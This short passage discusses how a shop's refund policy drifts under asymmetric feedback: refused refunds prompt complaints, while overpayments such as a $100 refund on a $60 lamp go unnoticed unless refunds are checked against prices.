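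Complaints will mostly lead the shop to loosen the policy. A customer who is denied a $105 refund will write to the shop, and the log will show the refusal. Nobody complains about a $100 refund on a $60 lamp, so the shop will find that mistake only if someone compares the refunds with the prices.
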